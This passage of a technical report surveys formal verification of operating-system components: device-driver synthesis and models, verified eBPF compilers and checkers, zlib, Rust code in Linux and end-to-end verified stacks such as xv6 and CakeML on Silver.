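If the specification describes everything the device can do, a program can search for a driver instead of checking a handwritten one. Leonid Ryzhyk and colleagues presented such a tool, Termite, in 2009. A later version treats the search as a game between the driver and the device. The driver's moves are reads and writes of registers, the device's moves are the steps its specification permits, and the driver must reach a goal whatever the device does.

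To solve such a game, one works backwards from the goal:

```
W0    =  all states in which the goal holds
Wk+1  =  Wk, plus every state in which the driver has a move
         after which every possible next state is in Wk
```

The sets grow until no new states can be added. If the final set contains the starting state, the driver can win, and its winning moves can be turned into code.

For the serial port, suppose the goal is that the byte b is in the queue or on the wire. W0 is the set of states that meet this goal. If the queue has room, the driver can reach W0 by writing b to DATA, whether or not the port also sends a byte, so these states join W1. If the queue is full, writing would lose b, so the only sensible move is to read STATUS again. But the port may never send a byte, so the driver cannot guarantee that it reaches W1. The specification therefore needs a fairness condition, such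 as "a full queue eventually sends a byte", which ensures that repeated reads of STATUS eventually return 1.

The driver also can't observe the queue directly. Its moves may depend only on what it has read so far, so it must read STATUS before its first write. The two-line driver above is the winning strategy.

A person still had to write two specifications, one of the device and one of the interface that the operating system expects from the driver. An error in either carried over into the generated driver. The 2014 version, Termite-2, let developers write parts of the driver and have the tool generate the rest, but they still had to write the DMA code by hand.

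### A disk that reads requests from memory

A disk controller that uses DMA takes its requests from main memory instead of receiving them through registers. The model has to describe what the device does to memory while the processor is running. xv6 uses a virtio disk, a standard kind of virtual disk that emulators such as QEMU provide. Leaving out most of the details, its specification is:

```
in memory:     requests, each with an operation, a disk address and a buffer address
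               a list of submitted requests and a list of finished ones
hidden state:  pending  the requests that the disk has started
               disk     the contents of every sector (512 bytes)
write NOTIFY:  tells the disk to look at the submitted list
at any time, the disk may
    start a submitted request, by adding it to pending
    copy one sector of a pending request between its buffer and the disk
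    finish a request whose sectors it has all copied, by adding it
        to the finished list and raising an interrupt
```

To write a block, the driver fills in a request, adds it to the submitted list and writes to NOTIFY. It also needs fence instructions so that the new list entry does not become visible to the disk before the contents of the request. The disk may read the buffer at any time until the request is finished, so if the driver reuses the buffer too early, the wrong data reaches the disk. If the driver reuses the buffer too early during a read, the disk overwrites whatever the kernel has since put there.

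In the xv6 proof, the driver transfers ownership of the request and its buffer to the disk when it submits the request, and regains it when the disk finishes. Until then, the proof rules do not let the driver change or free the buffer. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to prove that every possible step of the disk model follows these ownership rules, so the model is handled in the proof much like another core. They know of no earlier machine-checked kernel proof in which a DMA device runs alongside the processor.

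The file system also depends on how the disk behaves in a power failure. An xv6 disk block consists of two sectors, and the model guarantees only that the disk writes each sector completely or not at all. The file system first writes changes to a log, then commits them by writing a header. A failure halfway through writing the header's block would be dangerous if the header covered both sectors, but it occupies only the first 124 bytes. The first sector therefore determines whether the changes are committed, and the order in which the disk writes the two sectors doesn't matter.

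A disk may also report a write as finished while the data is still in its cache. During setup, a virtio driver can accept or decline the FLUSH feature. If it declines, the disk must store the data before reporting the write as finished. xv6 declines it, and the proof computes which feature bits the driver writes during setup and uses them to show that finished writes survive a power failure. If someone enabled FLUSH without adding the flush commands it requires, that step would fail.

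### A disk model that was too orderly

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's first disk model carried out requests in the order the driver submitted them. Their conformance tests also covered devices, and on QEMU the tests showed requests finishing in a different order. The model was too strict, so their theorem did not cover a disk that the kernel was using.

Suppose a kernel submits a log block and then, without waiting, submits the header that commits it. In the in-order model, the header can reach the disk only after the log block, so a proof of crash safety would succeed. On QEMU, the header might reach the disk first. If the power then failed, the kernel would restart, find a valid header and copy old data from the log into a file.

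xv6 does not make this mistake, and the correction revealed no new bug in its code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the model so that the disk can carry out requests in any order. They then had to change the driver's invariant and the proofs that used it. With an in-order disk, a single number can describe its progress, because the finished requests are always the first k. Without a fixed order, an invariant has to track each request separately.

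The proof of the file system did not depend on the order, because the specification of `virtio_disk_rw`, the function the file system calls to read and write blocks, had always allowed reordering. The error in the hardware model therefore affected only the driver's proof.

The same tests found smaller errors in the device models:

- The serial port has several one-byte registers next to each other, and the model did not cover a single read that spans more than one of them.
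- The model of the interrupt controller handled priority thresholds incorrectly.
- The disk model returned the wrong length for a finished request.

xv6 did not depend on any of these details. The serial port and disk tests ran only on QEMU, because the StarFive board and the CVA6 system have different serial ports and no virtio disk. These two models therefore match an emulator as far as the tests can tell, and nobody has compared them with a physical device.

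### Small drivers outside the kernel

LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, runs its drivers in user mode and makes them much simpler than Linux drivers. One of its Ethernet drivers, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same controller, according to Heiser.

The difference comes mostly from how LionsOS divides the work. It builds on the seL4 Device Driver Framework, in which a driver only moves data between the device and queues in shared memory. A separate component, the virtualiser, shares the device among several programs. Most components have fewer than 500 lines of code, and seL4 keeps them from interfering with one another, which makes it possible to verify each one separately. Heiser reports that early experiments with automated verification look feasible. For devices without a native driver, LionsOS can run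 an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, with an IOMMU to limit which memory the device can reach.

Pancake is a programming language that Heiser's group and its collaborators designed for such drivers. Every Pancake program has a precise meaning, which makes proofs easier than in C, where many operations are undefined. The compiler comes with a proof that the machine code keeps this meaning. In *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), Junming Zhao, Miki Tanaka and colleagues automatically translated a fast Ethernet driver into the input language of Viper, a verifier based on an SMT solver, and proved it correct. This proof also depends on an accurate description of the network card.

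### Where device specifications come from

The usual source for a device model is the datasheet, a manual in which the manufacturer describes the registers and the order in which software should use them. It is written in prose for programmers who can try things out on the device, and it may not explain what happens when software breaks the expected order. A proof has to account for every order the driver could use. Manufacturers also publish errata, which list ways a chip departs from its manual. They often give full documentation only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

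The hardware source code, from which the manufacturer makes the chip, settles such questions. But it describes individual signals and clock cycles, so someone has to derive a simpler model from it and prove that the two agree. Most manufacturers also keep it secret. Some vendors write a software model of a device so that driver developers can start work before the chip exists, and a specification could start from that model. An existing Linux driver shows one sequence of operations that works, but not which others would.

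Virtual devices are a much better case. The virtio standard is public and QEMU is open source, so anyone can examine both the description and the device. The xv6 project's three device models, for the serial port, interrupt controller and disk, total only 4,535 lines.

Those few lines are a serious problem for a grader, because the proof cannot check them. Testing exposed mistakes in all three device models. With the original disk model, a grader would have accepted a kernel that submits the log block and its header without waiting. The submitter can't supply the device model either, because the xv6 console bug, for instance, would not exist in a serial port model with an unlimited queue.

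Even when a device has no public specification, a grader can check that its driver follows the lock rule and other rules of the kernel interface. As with timing leaks, tests on the real device can justify rejecting a driver but not accepting one. Accepting a driver requires a model of the device, which more work on the proof does not provide. An AI system could write a model by experimenting with the device, but the experiments might miss rare behaviour, such as a request being reordered under heavy load.

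Each new device needs its own model. The StarFive board has a different serial port from the one in QEMU, so the theorem about xv6's console output does not apply to the board. Someone would have to write a model of the board's port, test it against the hardware, and then write and verify a new driver.

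## Verified parts of the Linux kernel: eBPF and other components

No one has written a functional specification of Linux as a whole, partly because of its size. Klaus (2026), in *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, counts more than 90,000 lines of Rust in the kernel, or about 0.2% of its code. That implies roughly 45 million lines in total, about 5,000 times as many as in the first verified version of seL4.

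It is also unclear what the specification should say. Manual pages and standards describe the system calls in prose, but Linux developers promise not to break existing programs, so undocumented behaviour becomes part of the contract once a program depends on it. They make no such promise about the kernel's internal functions and data structures, which change from one release to the next. A specification of an internal function can go out of date within months.

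Verification has got further with components whose job can be stated without describing the rest of the kernel. eBPF contains several of them.

### From bytecode to machine code

eBPF lets users add small programs to a running kernel, for example to filter network packets or measure performance. These programs run with kernel privilege, so the kernel has to confine them with software:

1. A compiler such as Clang turns the source code into eBPF bytecode, which consists of instructions for an imaginary 64-bit machine with eleven registers.
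2. A user process passes the bytecode to the kernel through a system call.
3. The kernel's safety checker examines the paths through the program. It rejects the program unless it can establish that every memory access is allowed and that the program always terminates.
4. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler in the kernel translates the bytecode into machine code.
5. The kernel attaches the machine code to an event, such as the arrival of a packet, and runs it whenever the event occurs.

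Linux developers call the eBPF safety checker "the verifier", although it is an ordinary C program with no correctness proof. A mistake in it can admit a dangerous program, and a mistake in the JIT compiler can make a safe program dangerous.

### Proving the compilers correct

A JIT compiler keeps each eBPF register in a processor register, a pair of registers or a slot on the stack. Let R(s, t) hold when every eBPF register in state s has its value in the right place in processor state t, and the two memories agree. The compiler is correct if it meets this condition:

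```
for every eBPF instruction i, and all s, t with R(s, t):
    if    the machine code emitted for i takes t to t′
    then  i takes s to some s′  and  R(s′, t′)
```

Correct compilation is again refinement, with the eBPF instruction as the specification and the instructions the compiler emits for it as the implementation. The refinement has to hold for every register and constant that an eBPF instruction can contain. The code that the compiler adds at the start and end of each program needs similar conditions.

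For example, eBPF's 32-bit addition clears the upper half of the 64-bit destination register. RISC-V's `addw` instruction fills the upper half with copies of bit 31 instead. If a program adds 1 to 0x7fffffff, the results are:

```
eBPF addition:    0x0000000080000000
RISC-V addw:      0xffffffff80000000
```

eBPF requires 32-bit operations to clear the upper half of the 64-bit destination register. On 64-bit RISC-V, a correct compiler has to emit extra instructions to do this, but Linux's compiler omitted them until 2019. The safety checker follows the eBPF rule, so it recorded a value below 2³² for a register that held a much larger one.

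Xi Wang, Nickolai Zeldovich and colleagues built the first verified compiler of this kind, Jitk, in 2014. It compiles classic BPF, the simpler predecessor of eBPF that Linux still uses to filter system calls. They wrote Jitk in Coq on top of CompCert, a verified C compiler, and proved that the machine code for any filter behaves as the filter does. Jitk could use CompCert's existing verified back ends for x86, Arm and PowerPC. It replaced the existing BPF compiler instead of checking it, and it remained a research system.

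Jitterbug, which Luke Nelson, Wang and colleagues presented in 2020, was designed to verify the compilers already in Linux. It builds on Serval, their tool for turning interpreters into verifiers. Jitterbug symbolically runs the compiler on one eBPF instruction with unknown operands, then symbolically runs the resulting machine code, and an SMT solver checks the condition above. The group found and fixed 16 previously unknown bugs in five compilers, for 32- and 64-bit x86, 32- and 64-bit Arm, and 64-bit RISC-V. They also wrote and verified a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V, and Linux accepted both the fixes and the new compiler. Including the earlier work with Serval, they fixed more than 30 bugs in Linux's BPF compilers.

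The proofs assume that the safety checker has rejected unsafe programs, because a program that reads invalid memory has no defined eBPF result for the compiler to preserve. They also apply to a model of the compiler written in the verification tool's language, so someone has to manually keep that model consistent with the C code in Linux.

### How the safety checker tracks values

According to the 2024 survey *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, nobody had formally investigated the whole safety checker, which supports many features and whose code changes a great deal in every kernel release. Most proofs cover value tracking, the part that works out which numbers each register may hold. The kernel needs this to decide, for example, whether an array index stays in bounds.

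For each register, the checker records an interval and a tristate number, or tnum, in which each bit is 0, 1 or unknown (x). Suppose a four-bit register `a` holds 8 or 10, so its tnum is 10x0 and its interval is [8, 10]. The program adds 2, whose tnum is 0010.

To add two tnums, the kernel adds them once with every unknown bit set to 0, which gives 1010, and once with every unknown bit set to 1, which gives 1100. A bit of the sum is unknown if these two results differ there or if it was unknown in either operand. The result is 1xx0:

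```
tnum 1xx0:            8, 10, 12 or 14
interval [10, 12]:    10, 11 or 12
both together:        10 or 12
```

Neither record is exact alone, but in this case the combination is. The method is sound if it never loses a possible value:

```
for every x that A allows and every y that B allows:
    A ⊕ B allows x + y
```

Here A and B are what the checker has recorded about the two operands, and ⊕ is its version of addition. Every other operation must meet the same condition. A result that allows too many values is still sound, but it may cause the checker to reject a safe program.

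*Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) verifies the kernel's tristate number (tnum) arithmetic and introduces a sound multiplication algorithm that is faster than the kernel's. Linux has adopted part of this work. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) gives the first machine-checked soundness proofs for tnum addition, union and multiplication that hold for numbers of any width.

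The records can also contradict each other. If the interval is [11, 11] and the tnum is 1xx0, no number satisfies both, so no real run reaches that point and the checker can abandon the path. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) addresses such cases.

### Agni and a wrong range

A proof about an algorithm does not show that the C code in a particular kernel follows it. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that automatically translates the verifier's C code for value tracking into logical formulas, so people don't have to rewrite the model for each release. Agni's soundness condition accounts for the verifier using intervals and tnums to refine each other.

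Agni's developers ran it on 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, and found 27 previously unknown bugs. Later patches, written for other reasons, had already fixed them all. A kernel without those patches would still contain the bugs, and nobody would have had a security reason to install the patches.

A wrong range can give an attacker control of the kernel, as Manfred Paul demonstrated in 2020 with the flaw CVE-2020-8835. After certain 32-bit comparisons, the checker tried to work out the lower 32 bits of a register from its 64-bit interval. It did this by cutting both ends of the interval down to 32 bits. The attack then works as follows:

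1. The program arranges for the checker to record the interval [1, 2³² + 1], while the register really holds 2.
2. Cut down to 32 bits, both ends of the interval equal 1. The checker records that the lower half of the register is exactly 1.
3. The program keeps only bit 1 of the register and shifts it right by one place. The checker computes 0, but the processor computes 1.
4. The program multiplies the result by any number it likes and uses the product as an offset into a buffer. The checker still computes 0, so it allows the access.

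The program can now read and write kernel memory outside the buffer. The soundness condition fails at step 2, because the interval allows 2 and the new record does not. Linux developers fixed the flaw by removing the faulty deduction.

### Letting the user supply the proof

The safety checker also rejects many safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two stack traces into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and may take up to 800 − u bytes, so it never passes the end of the buffer. But the checker tracks the start and the length separately, each as a value between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600.

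A relational analysis, which tracks connections between variables, can accept more programs. PREVAIL, a 2019 eBPF checker that runs outside the Linux kernel, bounds the difference between pairs of variables. This helps when a program compares a pointer with the end of a packet, and it lets PREVAIL handle loops without unrolling them. Bounding the sum of the start and the length above requires a richer analysis. Cai and colleagues consider such methods impractical inside the kernel because they would run too slowly and add too much code.

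The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), from 2025, leaves the kernel's analysis as it is and asks for a proof only when that analysis fails. Let P be the conditions under which the program reaches the doubtful instruction, and C the safety requirement. The kernel constructs the formula "P and not C", which in the example is:

```
0 ≤ u ≤ 800   and   u + (800 − u) > 800
```

If no value of u satisfies this formula, the access is safe. The kernel pauses its check and sends the formula to a user process, where the SMT solver cvc5 searches for a proof that it is unsatisfiable. A small proof checker in the kernel then examines any proof it finds. Proof-Carrying BPF, a similar system, generates the proofs during compilation and stores them in the program file.

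The proof for the stack traces has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The others show that u + (800 − u) equals 800, substitute 800 for the sum in the formula, and reach the contradiction 800 > 800.

The kernel writes the formula, so the user can't substitute an easier one, but the kernel must also check the proof correctly. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines of C. Some of its rewrite rules were false, and some steps accepted the user's conclusion without checking it. The researchers showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program into the kernel.

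The functional specification of their replacement, Keel, is written in Lean and is itself a working proof checker. The soundness argument uses a single invariant, that every conclusion reached so far follows from the kernel's formula. If a proof ends in "false", then "false" follows from the formula, so no values can satisfy the formula. Cai and colleagues proved that each of the 50 kinds of proof step preserves the invariant. One kind applies an equation from a table, so someone who adds an equation needs to prove only that equation.

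The checker that runs in the kernel is about 6,600 lines of C, which Cai and colleagues proved to be a refinement of the Lean checker. The C code may reject a valid proof, for example if the kernel runs out of memory, but it accepts only what the Lean checker accepts. They also proved that the C code's running time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of the input, so a small malicious proof can't tie up the kernel. On BCF's collection of 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted every proof that BCF accepted and 16 more valid ones, and was 1.3 times as fast in total.

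Keel still relies on the safety checker to construct the right formula. It also relies on a description of the kernel functions it calls, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. Keel would not have stopped the 2020 attack, because the kernel requires a proof only when its own analysis fails, and the checker had accepted the access based on a wrong range.

### zlib and its published standard

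zlib compresses data, and Linux includes a version of it for uses such as compressed file systems. In October 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude proved that Linux's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The proof belongs to a larger collaboration with the company Theorem, which Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

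RFC 1950, published in 1996, defines the zlib format independently of the Linux implementation. A zlib stream starts with a two-byte header and ends with a checksum of the uncompressed data. The header, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31. For example, the common header 78 9C is 30,876, or 31 × 996. The compressed data between the header and the checksum follows a companion standard, RFC 1951.

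The format determines what a valid stream decompresses to, but it allows many different streams for the same data. A compressor that stores its input unchanged, with the right headers, also conforms. Anyone who wants good compression has to require it separately.

A formal version of the standard could be reused for other implementations, but someone has to translate it from English, and a mistake in the translation would weaken every proof that uses it. In Linux, the code that calls zlib must also provide the input and output buffers and the working memory. File systems such as Btrfs do this, and they have not been proved correct in the same way. Any theorem about zlib itself must therefore assume that the buffers are valid and that nothing else changes them during the call. According to OpenNET, the project's proofs leave out concurrency, dynamic linking and abnormal hardware behaviour,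 among other things.

### Hypervisors and Rust code

Like SeKVM, Google's pKVM is a version of KVM with a small core that can be specified separately. It is designed to protect virtual machines and the Android kernel from each other. In 2025, a group at Cambridge published an executable specification of pKVM's behaviour. They compared it with the running hypervisor during tests and found several critical bugs, but this gives no guarantee for cases that the tests did not reach.

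Linux's Rust code is a newer target for verification. Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, started with Binder, which carries messages between Android apps and system services. Its driver must therefore parse bytes that any app can choose. Rust prevents many memory errors, but the code can still panic, meaning it stops when a run-time check fails. A panic in the kernel can bring down the whole device.

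Klaus asked the maintainers what to prove. They wanted proof that no input from user programs can cause a panic, and that cleaning up after a message exactly reverses the work done for it. Klaus proved the first property in Lean for the part of the driver that decodes objects. For every input, this code returns either a valid object or an error. The cleanup property specifies more of the driver's behavior, and it had not yet been proved in August 2026.

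The tools that translate Rust into Lean could not handle a union, a type that lets code read the same bytes in several ways. Klaus replaced it with a 40-byte array and functions that read at fixed positions. Compile-time checks compare those positions with the kernel's data structures. The proof also assumes an axiom about `size_of`, which returns the size of a type.

The boundary with the rest of Linux is the larger obstacle. Klaus ran the first stage of the translation on all 92,000 lines of the kernel's Rust. That stage failed on 28 whole packages, 27 of them because the tools had no model of the shared Rust layer through which drivers call the kernel. Once someone writes that model, many proofs can use it, but each proof will depend on how accurately the model describes the C code underneath.

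When C code has no specification, the old program can serve as the specification for a rewrite. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a Rust version of the parser for the video format descriptions that USB cameras send. The C parser had serious memory errors in 2008 and 2024. A fuzzer, which generates test inputs automatically, ran both versions on 54,019 inputs and in the end found no differences.

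An earlier difference arose because Klaus had compiled the C code without the compiler option that the kernel uses to make signed integers wrap around on overflow. The old program could serve as a specification only when compiled with the kernel's own settings.

The 2024 flaw arose because the parser counted the items in a description, allocated memory for that many, and then wrote more than it had counted. Klaus proved in Lean that the count in the Rust version is never too low. The proof that valid input never causes a panic is unfinished.

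Both versions also contained the same bug. They compute the size of a video frame as bits per pixel × width × height, divided by 8, and the product can overflow 32 bits. A frame of 16,384 × 8,192 pixels with 32 bits each has exactly 2³² bits, so the product wraps to 0 and the recorded size is 0. The fuzzer did not report this because the two versions gave the same result. Klaus found the bug by looking at the value. It does not corrupt memory, because the copying code uses the size of the allocated memory, but a size of zero makes the video setup fail.

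## Proofs that run from the processor to the application

Each proof about a part of Linux assumes something about the surrounding code, such as that a file system passes valid buffers to zlib. Proving the surrounding code correct replaces the assumption with a theorem. If the proofs extend down to the hardware and up to the programs people use, the final theorem can be stated entirely in terms of what someone outside the machine sees, such as the text on a console.

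### Why the layers in between cancel out

Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, proved such a theorem for a program that counts the words in its input. They wrote the program in CakeML, a functional language whose compiler has a correctness proof, and ran it on Silver, a processor that they designed and verified. The argument has three main parts:

1. The CakeML program prints the number of words in its input.
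2. The compiled machine code behaves as the CakeML program does, except that it may run out of memory and stop early.
3. The Silver circuit executes machine code as the instruction set prescribes.

It follows that the circuit, started with the right bytes in memory, eventually halts and, if it did not run out of memory, has printed the number of words. The definitions of CakeML and the instruction set do not appear in this conclusion, so a mistake in either cannot make it false. Suppose the formal instruction set defines a certain code as "subtract" when its author meant "add". The proof about the circuit succeeds only if the circuit subtracts, and the proof about the compiler succeeds only if the compiler never uses that code to add. If both proofs succeed, the machine still counts words correctly.

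Readers have to trust only the proof checker, the definition of a word count at the top, the formal meaning of Verilog (the language that describes the circuit) at the bottom, and the tools and parts that turn the Verilog description into working hardware.

Joining the layers also exposed a mistake in the compiler's theorem. The theorem assumed that the machine starts in a suitable state, but its conditions on pointer alignment contradicted one another. No state could satisfy them, so the theorem held whatever the compiler did. Lööw and colleagues noticed this only when they had to prove that Silver met the conditions.

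### From the CLI stack to a garage door

A verified stack is a computer system with proofs for every layer from the processor to the application. Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI) built an early one in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It had a verified processor, the FM9001, which a manufacturer made as a chip, and verified compilers for two small languages, one like Pascal and one like Lisp. Neither language had input or output, so a theorem about a program could describe only the results the program left in memory. CLI also verified Kit, a small kernel, in the machine code of an idealised processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich call this the first machine-checked proof of a kernel's implementation.

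Verisoft, a project of the 2000s, aimed at a theorem about an email client. Its processor, the VAMP, was much more realistic and could execute instructions out of order. The layers above it included a microkernel and a compiler for C0, a language similar to a subset of C. The hardware was still simplified and had only one core. An unverified tool translated the processor design into Verilog, and the compiler's parser was also unverified.

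The CakeML stack's proof extends down to the processor's Verilog, but the stack has no kernel. Its processor, Silver, runs one program at a time without device interrupts, and the program's input (at most about 5 MB) must already be in memory. Silver executes instructions one at a time, in order. The same kind of theorem covers the CakeML compiler running on Silver, but compiling a one-line program there takes about four hours, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor.

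Two systems built with Bedrock2, a C-like language for verified low-level software, interact with the outside world. The first, from 2021, controls a lightbulb, and its theorem describes the sequence of reads and writes to device registers. The proof extends down to a processor verified with Kami, a framework for designing hardware in Coq. The second is a garage-door server, which flips one bit of state when it receives an authenticated network message. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) presents a single theorem that covers all the software installed on the machine. The theorem's statement refers to machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves, but not to any programming language. Both systems use one core and have no kernel, interrupts, page tables or DMA.

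An application that runs on an unverified kernel needs assumptions about that kernel. Leip's theorem about a Linux program, for example, assumes that Linux grants the program's requests for memory and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove the kernel as well, but they start from a model of the processor instead of a verified design:

| System | Processor | Kernel | Applications |
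|---|---|---|---|
| CLI stack | verified, one core | Kit, on an idealised processor | small programs without input or output |
| Verisoft | verified, one core | microkernel | email client |
| CakeML on Silver | verified down to Verilog, one core | none | word count, sorting, a proof checker, the CakeML compiler |
| Bedrock2 | verified for the lightbulb, one core | none | lightbulb controller, garage-door server |
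| xv6 | modelled, eight cores | Unix-like, with a file system | shell and small commands |

### What the xv6 theorem says

The theorem covers the xv6 kernel and seven programs on its disk: `init`, the shell `sh` that it starts, and the commands `echo`, `cat`, `grep`, `sync` and `seccomp`. The model machine has eight cores, which all start at the first instruction of the compiled kernel. Power can fail between any two steps, even in the middle of an instruction. Memory then goes back to the bytes of the kernel file, while the disk keeps its contents. At the first start, the disk holds the image that xv6's build process produces.

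The only visible events are the power going on and off and the bytes that pass through the console. Roughly, the theorem is:

```
for every run of the machine:
    the kernel's invariants hold at every step, and
    if    the user types only commands that the theorem covers
    then  the console output is one that those commands permit
```

Some examples show how much this promises:

- After `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a fixed set of error messages, for instance because there was too little memory to start `echo`.
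- After `echo again > f` and a reboot, `cat f | grep a` must print `again`, with the same allowance for errors.
- `seccomp xx` runs an unverified program `xx` that cannot open files or kill other processes. The console may then show anything until the next reboot, because `xx` could keep running and print a fake shell prompt. The kernel stays safe, and `xx` can change only files that were already open when it started.
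- `echo xx > /sh` overwrites the shell. The theorem then promises nothing about the output, but it still guarantees the kernel's invariants.

### Ownership of memory and registers

Nobody could check all the interleavings of the cores and devices one by one, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich use concurrent separation logic, which they extended to the hardware in a framework called MachCSL. Its basic statement, such as `count ↦ 5`, means that the address `count` holds 5 and that the core or device with the statement owns the address, so no other core or device may read or write it. A proof can transfer ownership but cannot copy it.

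Suppose several cores increment a shared counter protected by a lock, `lk`, which is 0 when free and 1 when taken:

```
acquire(&lk);          // this core gains  count ↦ v
count = count + 1;     // a load, an addition and a store
release(&lk);          // this core gives up  count ↦ v + 1
```

No single core can own `lk`, because several may try to take the lock at once. An invariant owns it instead:

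```
at every moment
    either  lk = 0, and the invariant also owns  count ↦ v  for some v
    or      lk = 1, and the invariant owns nothing else
```

To take the lock, `acquire` repeats an atomic instruction that writes 1 to `lk` and returns the old value, until that value is 0. A 0 means that the invariant owned `count` until that moment. Since `lk` is now 1, the invariant no longer has to include ownership of `count`, so ownership passes to the core, and the proof can ignore other cores for the next three instructions. Without the call to `acquire`, the proof fails at the load because the core doesn't own `count`. The ghost permissions in Verus work in much the same way.

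A specification covers only what its code uses. Anything a caller owns and doesn't transfer to a function stays with the caller, unchanged, so the specification of `acquire` doesn't need a clause about the rest of memory.

A proof can use ownership to show that some code is unreachable. When xv6 loads a program, it allocates memory one page at a time, and it would panic if it reached the top address, where it has already mapped a page of its own. A malicious program file can specify that much memory. But reaching that address would require the kernel to own more physical pages than the machine has, which is a contradiction.

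Machine code has no built-in concept of a function that returns, and the processor keeps fetching instructions. MachCSL therefore specifies `acquire` in terms of running forever. Running the machine from the first instruction of `acquire` is safe if running it from the return address is safe once the core owns `count`. "Safe" means that every step has a defined meaning in the model and preserves the invariants. The whole kernel is one such endless run that begins at power-on.

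An adequacy theorem converts the result into a statement about the machine that does not mention ownership. Its proof starts from the power-on state and gives out ownership of each register, byte and device only once. This exposes unusable specifications. For example, a function whose precondition requires ownership of `count` twice is easy to "prove" correct, but no caller can satisfy that precondition.

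### Programs the kernel knows nothing about

The kernel must survive any program, so its proof cannot depend on what the program's code does. While a core runs a program, the following invariant holds:

- The core is in user mode, and its program counter and general registers may hold any values.
- The invariant owns the program's page table and every page that the table maps for the program, with any contents.
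- Any interrupt or error sends the core to the kernel's handler.

The proof covers every instruction the core might fetch. After each one, either the invariant still holds or the core has entered the kernel's handler, which has a separate proof. The program can't access the kernel's memory because the invariant owns every page the program can reach, and nothing else in the proof can own those pages at the same time.

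The first version of this invariant also required the core to be awake. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then discovered that a RISC-V instruction, `WRS.NTO`, lets an ordinary program put the core to sleep. They weakened the invariant to allow this, which is harmless because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel.

To show that `echo` prints the right words, the proof supplements kernel protection with an application invariant. This invariant requires that files such as `/init`, `/sh` and `/echo` still contain the original programs and that the console output so far is legal. Whenever a verified program makes a system call that prints or changes a file, its proof must show that the invariant still holds. The proof of `echo` can do this because `init` gives the shell the right to print, and the shell passes that right to `echo` and gets it back when `echo` exits. If someone overwrites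 the shell's file by typing `echo xx > /sh`, these guarantees no longer apply, and the proof falls back on the invariant for arbitrary programs.

### Three bugs in the file system

The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in `grep`. The hardest to spot was a race in `iput`, the function that a process calls when it has finished with an inode, the record that describes a file on disk. The kernel keeps a copy of each inode in use and counts the references to it. When a file has no name left and its last reference goes away, `iput` frees the inode. The old code marked the inode as free on disk, let go of its lock, and only then dropped the reference. Another process could act in between:

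```
process 1                process 2                      references   on disk
marks inode 7 free                                          1        free
                         creates a file, gets inode 7       2        in use
                         deletes it, drops a reference      1        in use
drops its reference                                         0        in use
```

Process 2 doesn't free the inode because it isn't dropping the last reference, and process 1 doesn't because it has already run the step that marks the inode free. The inode then belongs to no file and stays unusable until the next reboot. The bug was found because the proof of the function that allocates inodes could not be completed. In the corrected code, `iput` drops the reference first and then marks the inode free. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were not confident in this change until they had proved the kernel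 correct with it. They then added it to the official version of xv6.

A second bug let an ordinary program crash the kernel. If someone deleted a process's working directory and that directory's parent, the working directory's `..` entry referred to a free inode, and following it caused a panic. The proof could not proceed here because the function that looks up an inode by number requires evidence that nobody can free that inode. The kernel now returns an error.

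The third bug occurred when a write failed halfway. If a program asked the kernel to write data spanning two pages and the second page didn't exist, the kernel copied the first part into its cached copy of the disk block, hit the error and returned without recording the change in the file system's log. Reads then returned the new data until the cache reused the space, and the old data after that. The bug surfaced in the proof that every change to a cached block reaches the log.

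### Limits of the xv6 theorem

The xv6 theorem is a safety property. It restricts what the console may show but does not guarantee that anything will appear, so it does not rule out deadlock, although the specifications require the kernel to take its spinlocks in a fixed order. The kernel may also panic when it runs out of certain resources, such as space for inodes in memory. Silver's word-count theorem is stronger in this respect because it guarantees that the machine eventually halts.

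The theorem does not include noninterference either, and it applies only to a kernel whose code stays fixed after the proof. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a JavaScript engine that generates much of its machine code at run time. Its developers verified the engine by reusing the xv6 project's processor configuration and a few parts of MachCSL.

Finally, the xv6 proof relies on a model of the processor. An error in Silver's instruction set definition doesn't affect the final theorem, because both the software and the processor are verified against that definition. An error in the Sail model, however, can make the xv6 theorem false of real hardware. Closing this gap would require proving that a multicore processor with page tables, along with its shared memory and devices, matches its model, as the CHERIoT-Ibex proof does for one small core.

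## What verified kernels assume and how they have failed outside the proof

The processor model is the largest assumption left in the xv6 theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich list the others in their paper, and *What the Proofs Assume* lists those for seL4. In the table, "trusted" means that no proof covers the item, although people may have reviewed it.

| Item | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | trusted to match its formal model | official Sail model, tested on an emulator, a board and a simulated core |
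| Assembly code | trusted (about 340 lines on Arm) | proved |
| Boot code | trusted (about 1,200 lines) | proved |
| TLB and cache handling | trusted, with tests | proved for the model's TLB and instruction cache |
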